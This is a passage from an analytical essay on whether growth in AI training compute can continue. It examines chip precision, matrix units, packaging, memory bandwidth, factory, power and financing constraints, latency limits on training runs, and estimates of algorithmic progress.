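The NVFP4 speed is 3.5 × 10¹⁶ (35,000 trillion) operations a second, 35 times the top of Epoch AI's range. Nvidia also advertises 50,000 trillion, but that figure assumes the chip can skip some of the numbers because they are zeros. Wccftech's *nvidia vera rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists another 32-bit figure, 400 trillion for matrix multiplication. Rubin probably reaches that speed by combining several lower-precision operations in the matrix units.

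Epoch AI cites an internal Intel projection that chips would reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s around 2030. Rubin already far exceeds that speed in 16-bit arithmetic but is still well short of it in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

None of this refutes Epoch AI's model, which deliberately left out matrix units, low-precision numbers and 3D chip designs. Epoch AI said the forecast covered only the existing type of GPU. The predicted limit applies to one kind of arithmetic, and AI developers got around it by switching to another kind.

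The model's prediction that designers would simplify cores to fit more of them on a chip was wrong. Nvidia reports that Rubin has 336 billion transistors, or 11.7 million per core, which is close to the highest per-core figure for any AI chip in Epoch AI's data. Designers have used their extra transistors for things other than ordinary cores, mainly matrix units and on-chip memory.

### Fewer bits per number

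A computer stores a number such as 0.0312 as a few significant digits and an exponent. Multiplying two numbers by hand takes one small product for every pair of digits, so the work grows with the square of the number of digits, and the same is roughly true of a multiplier circuit. The FP32 format has 24 significant bits, so a multiplication takes 576 one-bit products. FP16 has 11 significant bits and takes 121 products, while NVFP4 has two and takes four. Speeds rise by less than the number of products falls, because the circuits must also handle exponents, add up the results and move data around.

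Shorter numbers also take up less memory. A 4-bit number needs an eighth of the space of a 32-bit one, and an eighth of the time to fetch.

Neural networks tolerate this rounding because each of their outputs is a sum of thousands of products, and many of the rounding errors cancel out. Four bits allow only sixteen codes, which in NVFP4 stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. To cover a wider range, each group of sixteen numbers shares a scale factor. Suppose a group contains 0.012, −0.031 and 0.058, and the scale factor is 0.01. Dividing by it gives 1.2, −3.1 and 5.8, which round to 1, −3 and 6. The chip then treats the original numbers as 0.010, −0.030 and 0.060. Developers who train models in four bits usually keep the most sensitive steps at higher precision.

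Shortening numbers can speed up chips only until the numbers reach one bit. Going from 32 bits to four took three halvings, and going from four bits to one would take two more. If each halving doubled the speed, chips would become another four times faster. Even that may be optimistic, because rounding errors grow as numbers get shorter, and a model that needs more parameters to compensate loses some of the benefit.

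### Matrix units

An ordinary GPU core multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. It also has to fetch an instruction, read the numbers and store the result, which can take more energy than the arithmetic. A matrix unit, which Nvidia calls a Tensor Core, spreads this overhead across a whole block of numbers. Multiplying two 16 × 16 blocks takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, but only 512 input numbers, each used sixteen times.

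Rubin's 896 matrix units are 15 times as fast in TF32 as its ordinary cores are in FP32. TF32 rounds 32-bit numbers to 19 bits before multiplying. This rounding accounts for some of the speedup, but most of it comes from the design of the units.

Designers can make this change only once, because adding matrix units cannot bring another fifteenfold gain when they already do most of a chip's arithmetic. Designers could specialise further, for instance by building chips for a single type of AI model, but such a chip would lose much of its value if researchers moved on to a different type. In 2023 Asterisk estimated that specialised designs might still make chips up to ten times faster, with a lot of uncertainty about whether they would bring any speedup.

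### Several dies in one package

Lithography machines can print only a limited area at once. Each of Rubin's two dies is about 800 mm², the largest size manufacturers can make, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). Nvidia puts both in one package and connects them with a fast link so they can work as a single GPU.

A second die doubles the speed of the package, but it also roughly doubles the cost of the silicon and the power it uses. Epoch AI notes that larger chips in general raise the speed of a GPU but not the amount of calculation per dollar. Customers gain quicker communication, because data travel faster between dies in a package than between packages. Counting two dies as one chip also overstates progress in chip speed. In the identity for training compute, a two-die package has twice the speed, but a company needs only half as many packages for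 the same total compute.

Engineers can repeat this step by adding a third and a fourth die, though it gets harder. In March 2026 Nvidia displayed Rubin Ultra, a successor due in 2027, with four compute dies and a terabyte of memory (Shilov, *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray, the world's first AI GPU*). Three months later, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) described a report that Nvidia had dropped the four-die version because of manufacturing concerns. But Nvidia has not given up on bigger packages. In November it announced Rubin HPC, a chip for scientific computing with more than 50,000 cores, planned for 2028. Tom's Hardware points out that so many cores would need more than two dies.

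### Stacking

The other way to fit more silicon into a package is to stack dies on top of each other. Memory makers already do this with dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main working memory of a computer. In high-bandwidth memory (HBM), several DRAM dies are stacked next to the GPU, and short connections link the stack to the GPU. The current standard, HBM4, has 2,048 data connections per stack, each carrying 8 billion bits a second, for a total of about 2 terabytes (TB) a second.

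Cost and heat limit how many layers of memory can be stacked. Asterisk put the price of the most advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at $120 per gigabyte in 2023, against about $3 for ordinary DRAM. DRAM holds each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away faster when it is warm, so a hot stack must refresh its data more often, which produces more heat. According to Asterisk, stacks of more than 12 layers might not be feasible for this reason. Lately, cost seems to be the bigger problem. *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia is moving Rubin Ultra from 12 layers to eight.

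Logic is harder to stack than memory because it runs hotter. Two layers of logic at full speed produce twice the heat of one, and all of that heat has to leave through the same surface. Nvidia plans to introduce 3D stacking in 2028 with a GPU called Feynman, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'* (2026). Given that date, Asterisk's estimate that packaging and 3D designs would raise transistor density at least tenfold by 2030 looks too high.

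*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) sets an aspirational goal of making AI training and inference 1,000 times as efficient within ten years, which would mean doubling efficiency every year. The plan relies on better algorithms as well as better hardware, including interleaved layers of memory and logic.

Shrinking transistors lowered the cost of each one because a manufacturer got more of them from the same processing steps. Stacking dies keeps the cost per transistor about the same or raises it, because the manufacturer has to make every layer. Stacking helps because data travels shorter distances, which takes less time and energy.

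| Source of improvement | Size of the gain so far | Can engineers repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number | 17.5× on Rubin, from TF32 to NVFP4 | At most two more halvings |
| Matrix units | Up to 15× on Rubin | No, apart from narrower specialisation |
| More dies per package | 2× on Rubin | Yes, but cost and power rise in proportion |
| Stacked memory | Most of a 12× rise in bandwidth since the A100 | Yes, within limits of cost and heat |
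| Stacked logic | None yet in Nvidia's AI chips | Probably, if engineers can remove the heat |

The two largest gains in the table have the least room to continue. If engineers achieve both remaining halvings of precision over the next ten years, each doubling the speed, and density grows at A14's 7.7% a year, chips would become 8.4 times as fast over the decade. That is a factor of 1.24 a year, compared with 1.41 in Epoch AI's measurements. If the other factors kept growing as before, effective compute would grow about ninefold a year instead of tenfold. Larger packages and stacking could make up the difference, but buyers would have to pay for the extra silicon.

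### The memory wall

Faster arithmetic is useful only if data reach the chip fast enough. The gap between how fast a chip calculates and how fast it receives data is called the memory wall. One measure of it is the chip's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth, which is the number of operations the chip must perform on each byte to stay busy. Rubin's memory delivers 19.2 TB a second, and the chip needs 208 operations per byte with 16-bit numbers and about 1,820 with 4-bit numbers.

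Generating text for one user requires too few operations per byte read from memory to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. A language model with 100 billion parameters stored in four bits each takes up 50 gigabytes. To produce one token, the chip must read every parameter, which takes 2.6 milliseconds. It performs two operations per parameter, or four per byte, and these 200 billion operations take 0.006 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle 99.8% of the time.

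The usual remedy is to serve many users at once. If the chip produces tokens for 456 users together, it can use each parameter 456 times after reading it once, and the calculation then takes as long as the reading. In practice, the chip must also read stored data from each user's conversation, so this balance is harder to reach. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reports that Nvidia's engineers describe this stage as limited by memory.

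Training moves less data per operation because all the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations. The chip has to move at least 3n² numbers, two matrices in and one out. At two bytes per number, that is at most n/3 operations per byte. Rubin can perform 208 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so the matrices need at least 624 rows and columns to keep it fully busy. Matrices with 8,192 rows and columns allow up to about 2,700 operations per byte, 13 times the number required.

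Larger models tend to use larger matrices, so the memory wall does not automatically get worse as models grow. However, a chip's on-chip memory (SRAM) cannot hold very large matrices all at once, so the chip works through them block by block and reads some of the data repeatedly. Halving this traffic requires blocks twice as wide and twice as tall, which take up four times as much SRAM, and SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking.

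Raising memory bandwidth has also been difficult. Nvidia raised its target for Rubin from 13 TB a second in early 2025 to 22 in January 2026, but memory makers struggled to supply parts that fast. In September 2026 Nvidia lowered the published figure to 19.2 without an announcement. TechRadar notes that this is still 2.4 times the bandwidth of Blackwell, the previous generation. AMD's MI455X instead uses 12 stacks and runs each connection below the HBM4 standard's maximum speed, reaching 23.3 TB a second.

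### "GPT-5 in 2040"

A 2023 article in Asterisk calculated what would happen if the memory wall limited AI progress. It started with a six-month training run on A100 chips at 60% utilisation and attributed the other 40% of the time, about two and a half months, to moving data to and from memory. It assumed that companies would let this time double at most, and that bandwidth would keep growing by 19% a year, the rate at which DRAM bandwidth had grown 30-fold over the previous 20 years.

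On these assumptions, training compute could grow at most 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. Asterisk wrote that such a world "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040". These limits seem to account only for growth in bandwidth. If the transfer time were also allowed to double, they would be about 7-fold and 36-fold, which is still very slow growth.

This was one of several scenarios in the Asterisk essay, which did not present it as the most likely. The essay listed ways to ease the memory bottleneck, including stacked memory and algorithms that access memory less often. FlashAttention, an algorithm that performs part of a language model's computation with fewer memory accesses, had tripled the training speed of GPT-2. If the bottleneck eased by a factor of ten or more, compute could grow 100- to 1,000-fold by 2030, according to the essay.

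OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 15 years before the date in the scenario, and has since reached GPT-6.2. Memory bandwidth is a better test of the scenario than version names, which don't measure compute. The A100, released in 2020, had about 1.6 TB a second, and Rubin has 12 times as much. At the scenario's rate, bandwidth would have grown only 2.8-fold in those six years.

The assumption about bandwidth failed because AI chips did not follow the 20-year trend for DRAM. Their makers were willing to pay for HBM, then for wider connections and more stacks, so memory bandwidth has nearly kept up with 16-bit arithmetic. The A100 needed 195 operations per byte read from memory to be fully used, and Rubin needs 208. The gap has widened more for 4-bit arithmetic, where Rubin needs 1,820 operations per byte. Part of that increase arises because a byte holds two 4-bit numbers but only half of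 a 16-bit one. Per number, Rubin needs about 910 operations at 4 bits and 417 at 16 bits.

Memory traffic also need not grow in step with compute, as the scenario assumed it would. When two matrices each become twice as wide and twice as tall, multiplying them takes eight times as many operations but only four times as much data. Each additional chip also comes with its own memory, so total memory bandwidth grows with the number of chips. The difficulty then shifts to moving data between chips, which becomes a serious constraint in very large clusters.

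### A forecast of plentiful room

Optimistic forecasts about hardware also have a mixed record. In 2021 the pseudonymous writer Veedrac argued that chips were nowhere near their physical limits. According to Epoch AI's summary, Veedrac concluded that transistor density would probably increase another 20 to 100 times, depending on whether 3D stacking succeeds.

The lower figure came from the industry's roadmap, which implied about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028. Nvidia's GPUs had around 50 million at the time. Stacking would add to the roadmap's figure. Veedrac recognised that DRAM had become a bottleneck, but so many alternatives were in development that one seemed almost certain to replace it. One was a memory made of carbon nanotubes, which open and close like tiny switches. If all this failed, companies and governments could still build much bigger systems by spending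 more.

Rubin has about 210 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly four times the 2021 figure. To reach a billion by 2028, density would have to rise almost fivefold in two years, but A14 offers an increase of about 25%. The roadmap and the part of the forecast that relied on it were too optimistic.

Veedrac reviewed the forecast about four years later and found that progress in density had been poor. Veedrac conceded that the original argument should have reflected how serious the stall in SRAM would be, and that it had been too optimistic about new memory types. Most of these now get little attention, and 3D XPoint, one of the few to reach the market, is no longer in production. Having ten candidate technologies helps little if each has only a tiny chance of success. Ordinary DRAM did better than Veedrac had expected. Its density still doubles about once a decade, and manufacturers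 now have more credible plans to build its cells in three dimensions.

Other parts of the forecast held up. Connections between chips became at least as fast as Veedrac predicted, and chipmakers assembled much larger systems, although Veedrac's example, Tesla's Dojo, failed. It is too early to judge the claims about stacked logic. The prediction about money was right, as AI companies have since spent far more on chips than they did in 2021.

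## Building more chips: factories, power and money

AI companies can keep adding compute after chips stop improving, as long as they can buy more chips. Using more chips has been the largest source of growth in training compute so far. In Epoch AI's data on 63 leading models released since 2018, it accounted for about 40% of that growth on a multiplicative scale, compared with 33% for longer training runs and 27% for faster chips. Its share rose to 48% when Epoch AI counted only the five largest models at any time instead of the top ten. These shares are rough, since the number of chips could have grown by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9 per year.

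### If chips stopped improving

The interim edition of the international AI safety report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), reviewed the evidence with advisers from 30 countries. It argued that slower progress in GPUs would have "only a limited impact on scaling", because companies had increased compute mainly by using more GPUs. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also attributed most of the growth in compute to spending on more chips. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), says that AI progress could slow or level off before 2030. It gives shortages of data and energy as example causes, but not slower chips.

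A calculation with round numbers supports the 2024 argument. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, and better chips contribute a factor of 1.35 to that growth. That factor is realistic, because Bengio estimates that compute per dollar rose 50- to 200-fold over fifteen years, or 1.30- to 1.42-fold a year. If chips stop improving and nothing else changes, compute grows by 4 / 1.35, or about threefold a year, and its doubling time rises from 6 to 7.7 months. After five years, compute has grown 228-fold instead of 1,024-fold, and it takes about 17 more months to reach 1,024-fold.

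But two of the other factors cannot keep growing for long. One is the length of training runs. Epoch AI finds that training time for leading language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. A company that starts later can use newer chips and methods, so a very long run produces an outdated model. On current trends, runs will reach nine months around 2027. If run length and chip performance both stopped growing, compute in the example would grow 2.1-fold a year, doubling every 11 months. Companies might then accept longer runs, because waiting would no longer get them better chips.

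The other is spending. Price-performance is the amount of calculation a buyer gets per dollar of hardware. If it stays flat, four times as much compute costs four times as much money. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. The table shows what a company starting from that level would have to spend to quadruple its compute every year.

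| Years from now | Yearly spending if chips improve 1.35-fold a year | Yearly spending if chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| 1 | $119 billion | $160 billion |
| 3 | $1.0 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| 5 | $9.1 trillion | $41 trillion |

The company could not sustain its spending on either path. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts the combined pay of all the world's workers at about $60 trillion a year. The company's spending would exceed that after 5.3 years without better chips and 6.7 years with them, so better chips would add only about 1.4 years.

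Chip performance matters much more after spending levels off. If a company's budget stops growing, the amount of compute it buys each year still rises by 35% annually while chips improve, but stops rising if they do not. The safety report's argument therefore holds now, while spending is rising steeply, but not in the longer run.

### Factories, packaging and memory

The world's supply of AI chips is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a GPU from 2022. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the total at over 15 million in January 2026. The computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's Rubin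 chips.

Growth of 2.5-fold a year in the world's AI compute is a little too slow to support fourfold growth in training compute. While training runs lengthen by a factor of 1.4 a year, the computing capacity of the chips used in a run must grow 2.9-fold. Once runs stop lengthening, it must grow fourfold. Leading developers can outpace the total supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their use quadrupled every year while the total grew 2.5-fold, a share of 25% would reach 100% in about three years, after which their use could grow no faster than the supply.

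**Factories.** In 2024 chip factories had plenty of room to make more AI chips. Epoch AI calculated that two million H100s, the number Nvidia was expected to ship that year, would use only about 5% of TSMC's 5 nm capacity. Nvidia could also outbid phone makers for more. There is probably much less room now, since high-performance computing brought in 57% of TSMC's revenue by late 2025.

Once AI chips have displaced most other products, further growth requires new factories. Each takes three to five years to build, according to Bengio, and needs EUV lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC's total capacity grew just 8% a year from 2014 to 2023. Epoch AI estimated that it could grow 27% a year if TSMC raised its investment by 50% a year. At that rate, and with chips improving 1.35-fold a year, the supply of new compute would grow 1.7-fold a year, a marked slowdown.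 If chips stopped improving, it would grow 1.27-fold a year.

**Packaging.** After making the dies, TSMC mounts the GPU and its stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a silicon base. In 2024 this step limited production more than the supply of wafers did. TSMC was then expanding its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 34,000 at the end of 2024, and planned to increase it by 60% a year through 2026.

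**Memory.** High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was the other bottleneck in 2024, when manufacturers had already sold nearly all their output until 2026. One analyst firm expected production to grow 45% a year to 2028. Memory still seems scarce, since high prices reportedly led Nvidia to plan shorter stacks for Rubin Ultra.

These bottlenecks have not prevented large increases in output. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The newer chips are also faster, so the total computing power shipped doubled to two million H100-equivalents. Some of this increase may have reduced other chipmakers' output, since they compete for the same factories and memory. Epoch AI's guide to AI chips, updated in November 2026, still describes demand as exceeding supply.

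### Power and construction time

An H100 uses about 1,700 watts at its peak, including cooling, networking and other equipment. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 of them, which required 27 megawatts. Epoch AI's study used this run to estimate the power needed in 2030 for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 5,000 times as large. It projected that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and that the run would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts (GW).

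That calculation assumes that chips become four times as energy-efficient. If their efficiency stopped improving, the same run would need more than 20 GW, about as much as all US data centres used in 2024. A slowdown in chip technology would therefore tighten the power constraint as well as raise costs.

The Decoder reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips required over 10 GW of power. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the figure at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's power use. The United States generates 477 GW on average, so the main difficulty is delivering enough power to a particular site on time. The table gives typical delays from Epoch AI's study and, for chip factories, from Bengio.

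| What a company has to wait for | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Gas or solar plant | Under 2 years |
| Electrical transformers | Up to 2 years |
| Chip factory | 3–5 years |
| Power station of more than 3 GW | About 5 years |
| Connection of a new power plant to the US grid | About 5 years |
| Transmission line | About 10 years |

Companies can avoid some of these delays at a manageable cost by building next to existing power plants or generating their own electricity. Epoch AI calculated that new gas plants would have added about 20% to the cost of H100s in 2024, and that power would equal about 40% of the cost of GPUs by 2030. The share would rise because price-performance was improving faster than energy efficiency, so each dollar spent on chips would buy hardware that used more power.

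Companies can build data centres quickly. The size of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. xAI's Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 the following February. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had found a doubling time of nine months for the leading AI supercomputers, so construction does not seem to have slowed. Long construction times limit how fast supply can respond to demand, but not how much companies can eventually build.

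### Finance

Big technology companies used to pay for data centres out of their earnings. By June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Once it does, they have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, and expansion depends more on what investors and lenders think of AI.

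Anthropic has made large spending commitments because it expects to keep growing. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That sum would cover 22 years of compute at the current rate of spending, or about two and a half years if spending keeps growing fourfold a year. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion, after growing 144% in the second. Growth of 47% a quarter compounds to 4.7-fold a year, enough to keep up with fourfold growth in spending. If revenue growth slows much further, the commitments will be hard to meet.

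Investors became more doubtful in the autumn of 2026. An index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Reuters linked a sharp fall on 5 November to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and the pace of data centre construction in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*. Falling share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, though they do not stop construction by themselves.

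Finance could limit chip numbers faster than any other constraint. A shortage of factories or power would slow growth over several years, whereas investors could stop funding new data centres within months. Physical compute would then level off without reaching any technical limit, though researchers could still use the existing chips to find better algorithms.

### Limits on a single training run

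Buying more chips speeds up a training run only if the chips can exchange data quickly enough. Chen and colleagues call data movement the dominant bottleneck for large models. In training, the chips process a batch of tokens and update the model's parameters before starting the next batch, so developers can only divide the work within a batch. They can give different chips different tokens, different layers of the model or different parts of the same matrix. The developers of Falcon-180B split the tokens 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices 8 ways, using 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs.

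Multiplying large matrices requires moving less data per operation than multiplying small ones, so splitting a multiplication among chips increases the data they must move per operation. Compared with one chip doing the whole multiplication, each of eight chips sharing it equally does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter as much data, which is twice as much per operation. With enough chips, moving data takes longer than calculating, and utilisation falls.

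In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) estimated when this would happen. They simulated three-month training runs on H100s and searched for the fastest way to divide the work. They defined the limit of efficient training as the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For models that use all their parameters on every token, the limit was about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A company could do larger training runs by accepting lower utilisation, but only up to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

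This second limit, called the latency wall, comes from the fixed delay in starting a calculation on a chip and sending the result to others. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* works it out for a model with 120 layers:

1. Each layer involves two matrix multiplications on the way forward through the model and two on the way back. With a delay of 9 microseconds for each, a batch takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds.
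2. Three months is long enough for about 1.8 billion batches. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model can train on 7.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
3. A common rule for using compute efficiently is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model has about 370 trillion parameters.
4. Training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, or roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Adding chips changes none of these numbers, so the limit holds as long as the assumptions do, but it is very sensitive to them. Doubling the batch size doubles the number of tokens, which also doubles the size of the model, so the limit rises fourfold. Halving the delay also raises it fourfold, and training for nine months instead of three raises it ninefold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations show that the efficiency limit also depends heavily on the assumptions.

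| Assumptions | Training compute at which efficiency falls |
|---|---|
| H100s with ordinary networks | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Nvidia's fastest links between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both of these improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Ordinary hardware, but batch size grows faster with model size | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

Delays may be hard to reduce with better hardware, because they have improved less than any other major aspect of GPU performance since 2017. Larger batches could help far more, but beyond a certain size, enlarging the batch barely improves each adjustment to the model, and researchers do not know how quickly that size increases as models grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the figure in the bottom row rather optimistic. Under a different estimate of how batch size can grow, the limit is about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

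A company would probably run out of money before it reached the latency wall. At September 2024 rental prices, a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars. The wall also limits only individual training runs, so a company could still use additional chips to serve customers or test many research ideas at once.

A company may want to divide a training run among several data centres to draw on different power grids, and the distance between them is a fairly small problem. Epoch AI's 2030 study considered an 11,000 km fibre-optic loop connecting sites across the United States. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go around the loop, and each adjustment of the model requires two trips, so a 300-day run could include about 240 million adjustments. If each adjustment used a batch of 60 million tokens, that would be enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The sites would also need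 much more capacity to carry data between them, but extra fibre is cheap compared with the chips.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's study combined these limits to forecast the largest training run feasible by 2030. It estimated how large a run each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
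| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 4 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible. Such a run would continue the trend of fourfold growth a year until 2030. Power was the constraint most likely to take effect first, followed by chips. Training data was the most uncertain constraint. The searchable web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the higher estimates depend on how much models can learn from images and video. The study left out data generated by AI models, which might remove this constraint but would require extra compute.

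So far, the supply of chips has grown about as fast as the study expected. It assumed that production would rise by 30–100% a year and that new chips would get 44% faster each year, which together give annual growth of 1.9- to 2.9-fold. Actual growth has been 2.5-fold. In the median forecast, a single run could use 100 million H100-equivalents, about 26% of a world total of roughly 385 million. If the stock of 15 million in January 2026 grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach that total by the middle of 2029.

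Power for AI has probably grown faster than expected. The study projected about 30 GW for AI data centres in the United States by 2030, and AI was already using tens of gigawatts worldwide by July 2026. Demand has also been stronger than expected. Epoch AI suggested in 2024 that investors might fund much larger runs if a model such as GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in its first year. Anthropic alone now earns almost that much each quarter.

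Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, again concluded that growth would probably continue until 2030. It listed a change in investor sentiment, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* estimates that leading models would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment by 2030.

The 2024 study forecast what would be feasible, and companies have not necessarily trained models that large. Its trend implies runs of about 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, but Anthropic disclosed using less than 10²⁶ for most of the models it released that year. One likely reason is that companies need the same chips to serve customers. The study assumed that companies would use about 80% of their compute for training, but Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the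 capacity to produce them.

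## Getting more capability from the same hardware

Companies can raise a model's performance without using more compute by improving its design, its training data or the way it learns. This algorithmic progress could offset a slowdown in hardware improvement, as long as it does not depend on a growing supply of chips.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute models needed to reach the same performance in different years. Two models rarely perform exactly alike, so researchers fit a formula to many models and use it to estimate the trend.

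The older estimate of 2.8-fold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compared how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word of standard texts. The compute needed for a given result could have halved as often as every 5 months (a 5.3-fold yearly gain) or as rarely as every 14 months (a 1.8-fold gain).

Predicting words is a poor test of recent models, which developers also train to reason and use tools. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on many different tests instead. No single test covers the whole period, because early models fail everything on a hard test and recent ones pass everything on an easy one. The solution was item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each test together:

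**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (capability − difficulty)))**

The parameter a measures how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model two points above the test's difficulty scores 88%, and a model two points below it scores 12%. All the tests share one scale, so researchers can compare two models that never took the same test. Epoch AI built its capabilities index on this work. On this scale, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

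If algorithms improved sixfold a year instead of 2.8-fold, they would account for more of the growth in effective compute, and the share from faster chips would fall from 15% to about 11%. Effective compute would still grow sixfold a year if all hardware factors stopped growing and algorithms kept that pace.

Estimates are much higher when researchers measure how much less compute later models need to match earlier ones. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes this approach. But developers who are catching up can copy proven methods and train on text written by stronger models, and the estimates don't count the compute that went into those models. The 60-fold figure is therefore a better guide to how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls than to how quickly the best models improve.

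The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, avoids some of these problems by keeping the hardware and the task the same. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. That is a 33-fold speedup over roughly two years, or nearly sixfold a year. Some of the speedup came from code that uses the chips better, and gains in a tiny model may not carry over to a large one.

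| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | Prediction of text, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Capability across many tests | about 6× |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Time to train one small model | nearly 6× |
| Scher (2025) | Later models catching up with earlier ones | perhaps 60× |

### Frontier models trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP

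In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Some of the 2026 Claude models that used less than 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the state of the art. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish added that many of the models below that threshold used far less, and that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models.

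A rough calculation supports Kaplan's claim. Epoch AI's figures imply that GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is five times as large. Algorithmic progress of sixfold a year multiplies effective compute by 216 over three years. Combined with the larger run, that raises effective compute about 1,080-fold, and algorithms account for 77% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Even if algorithms improved only 2.8-fold a year, they would account for 66%.

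But these figures cover only the training of each model, not the experiments that produced the methods. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company with few chips might be able to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP but be unable to discover how to make such a good model with that much compute.

### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers track its progress with the loss, or log-perplexity, which falls as the model's predictions improve. To calculate it, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token, then average the results. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

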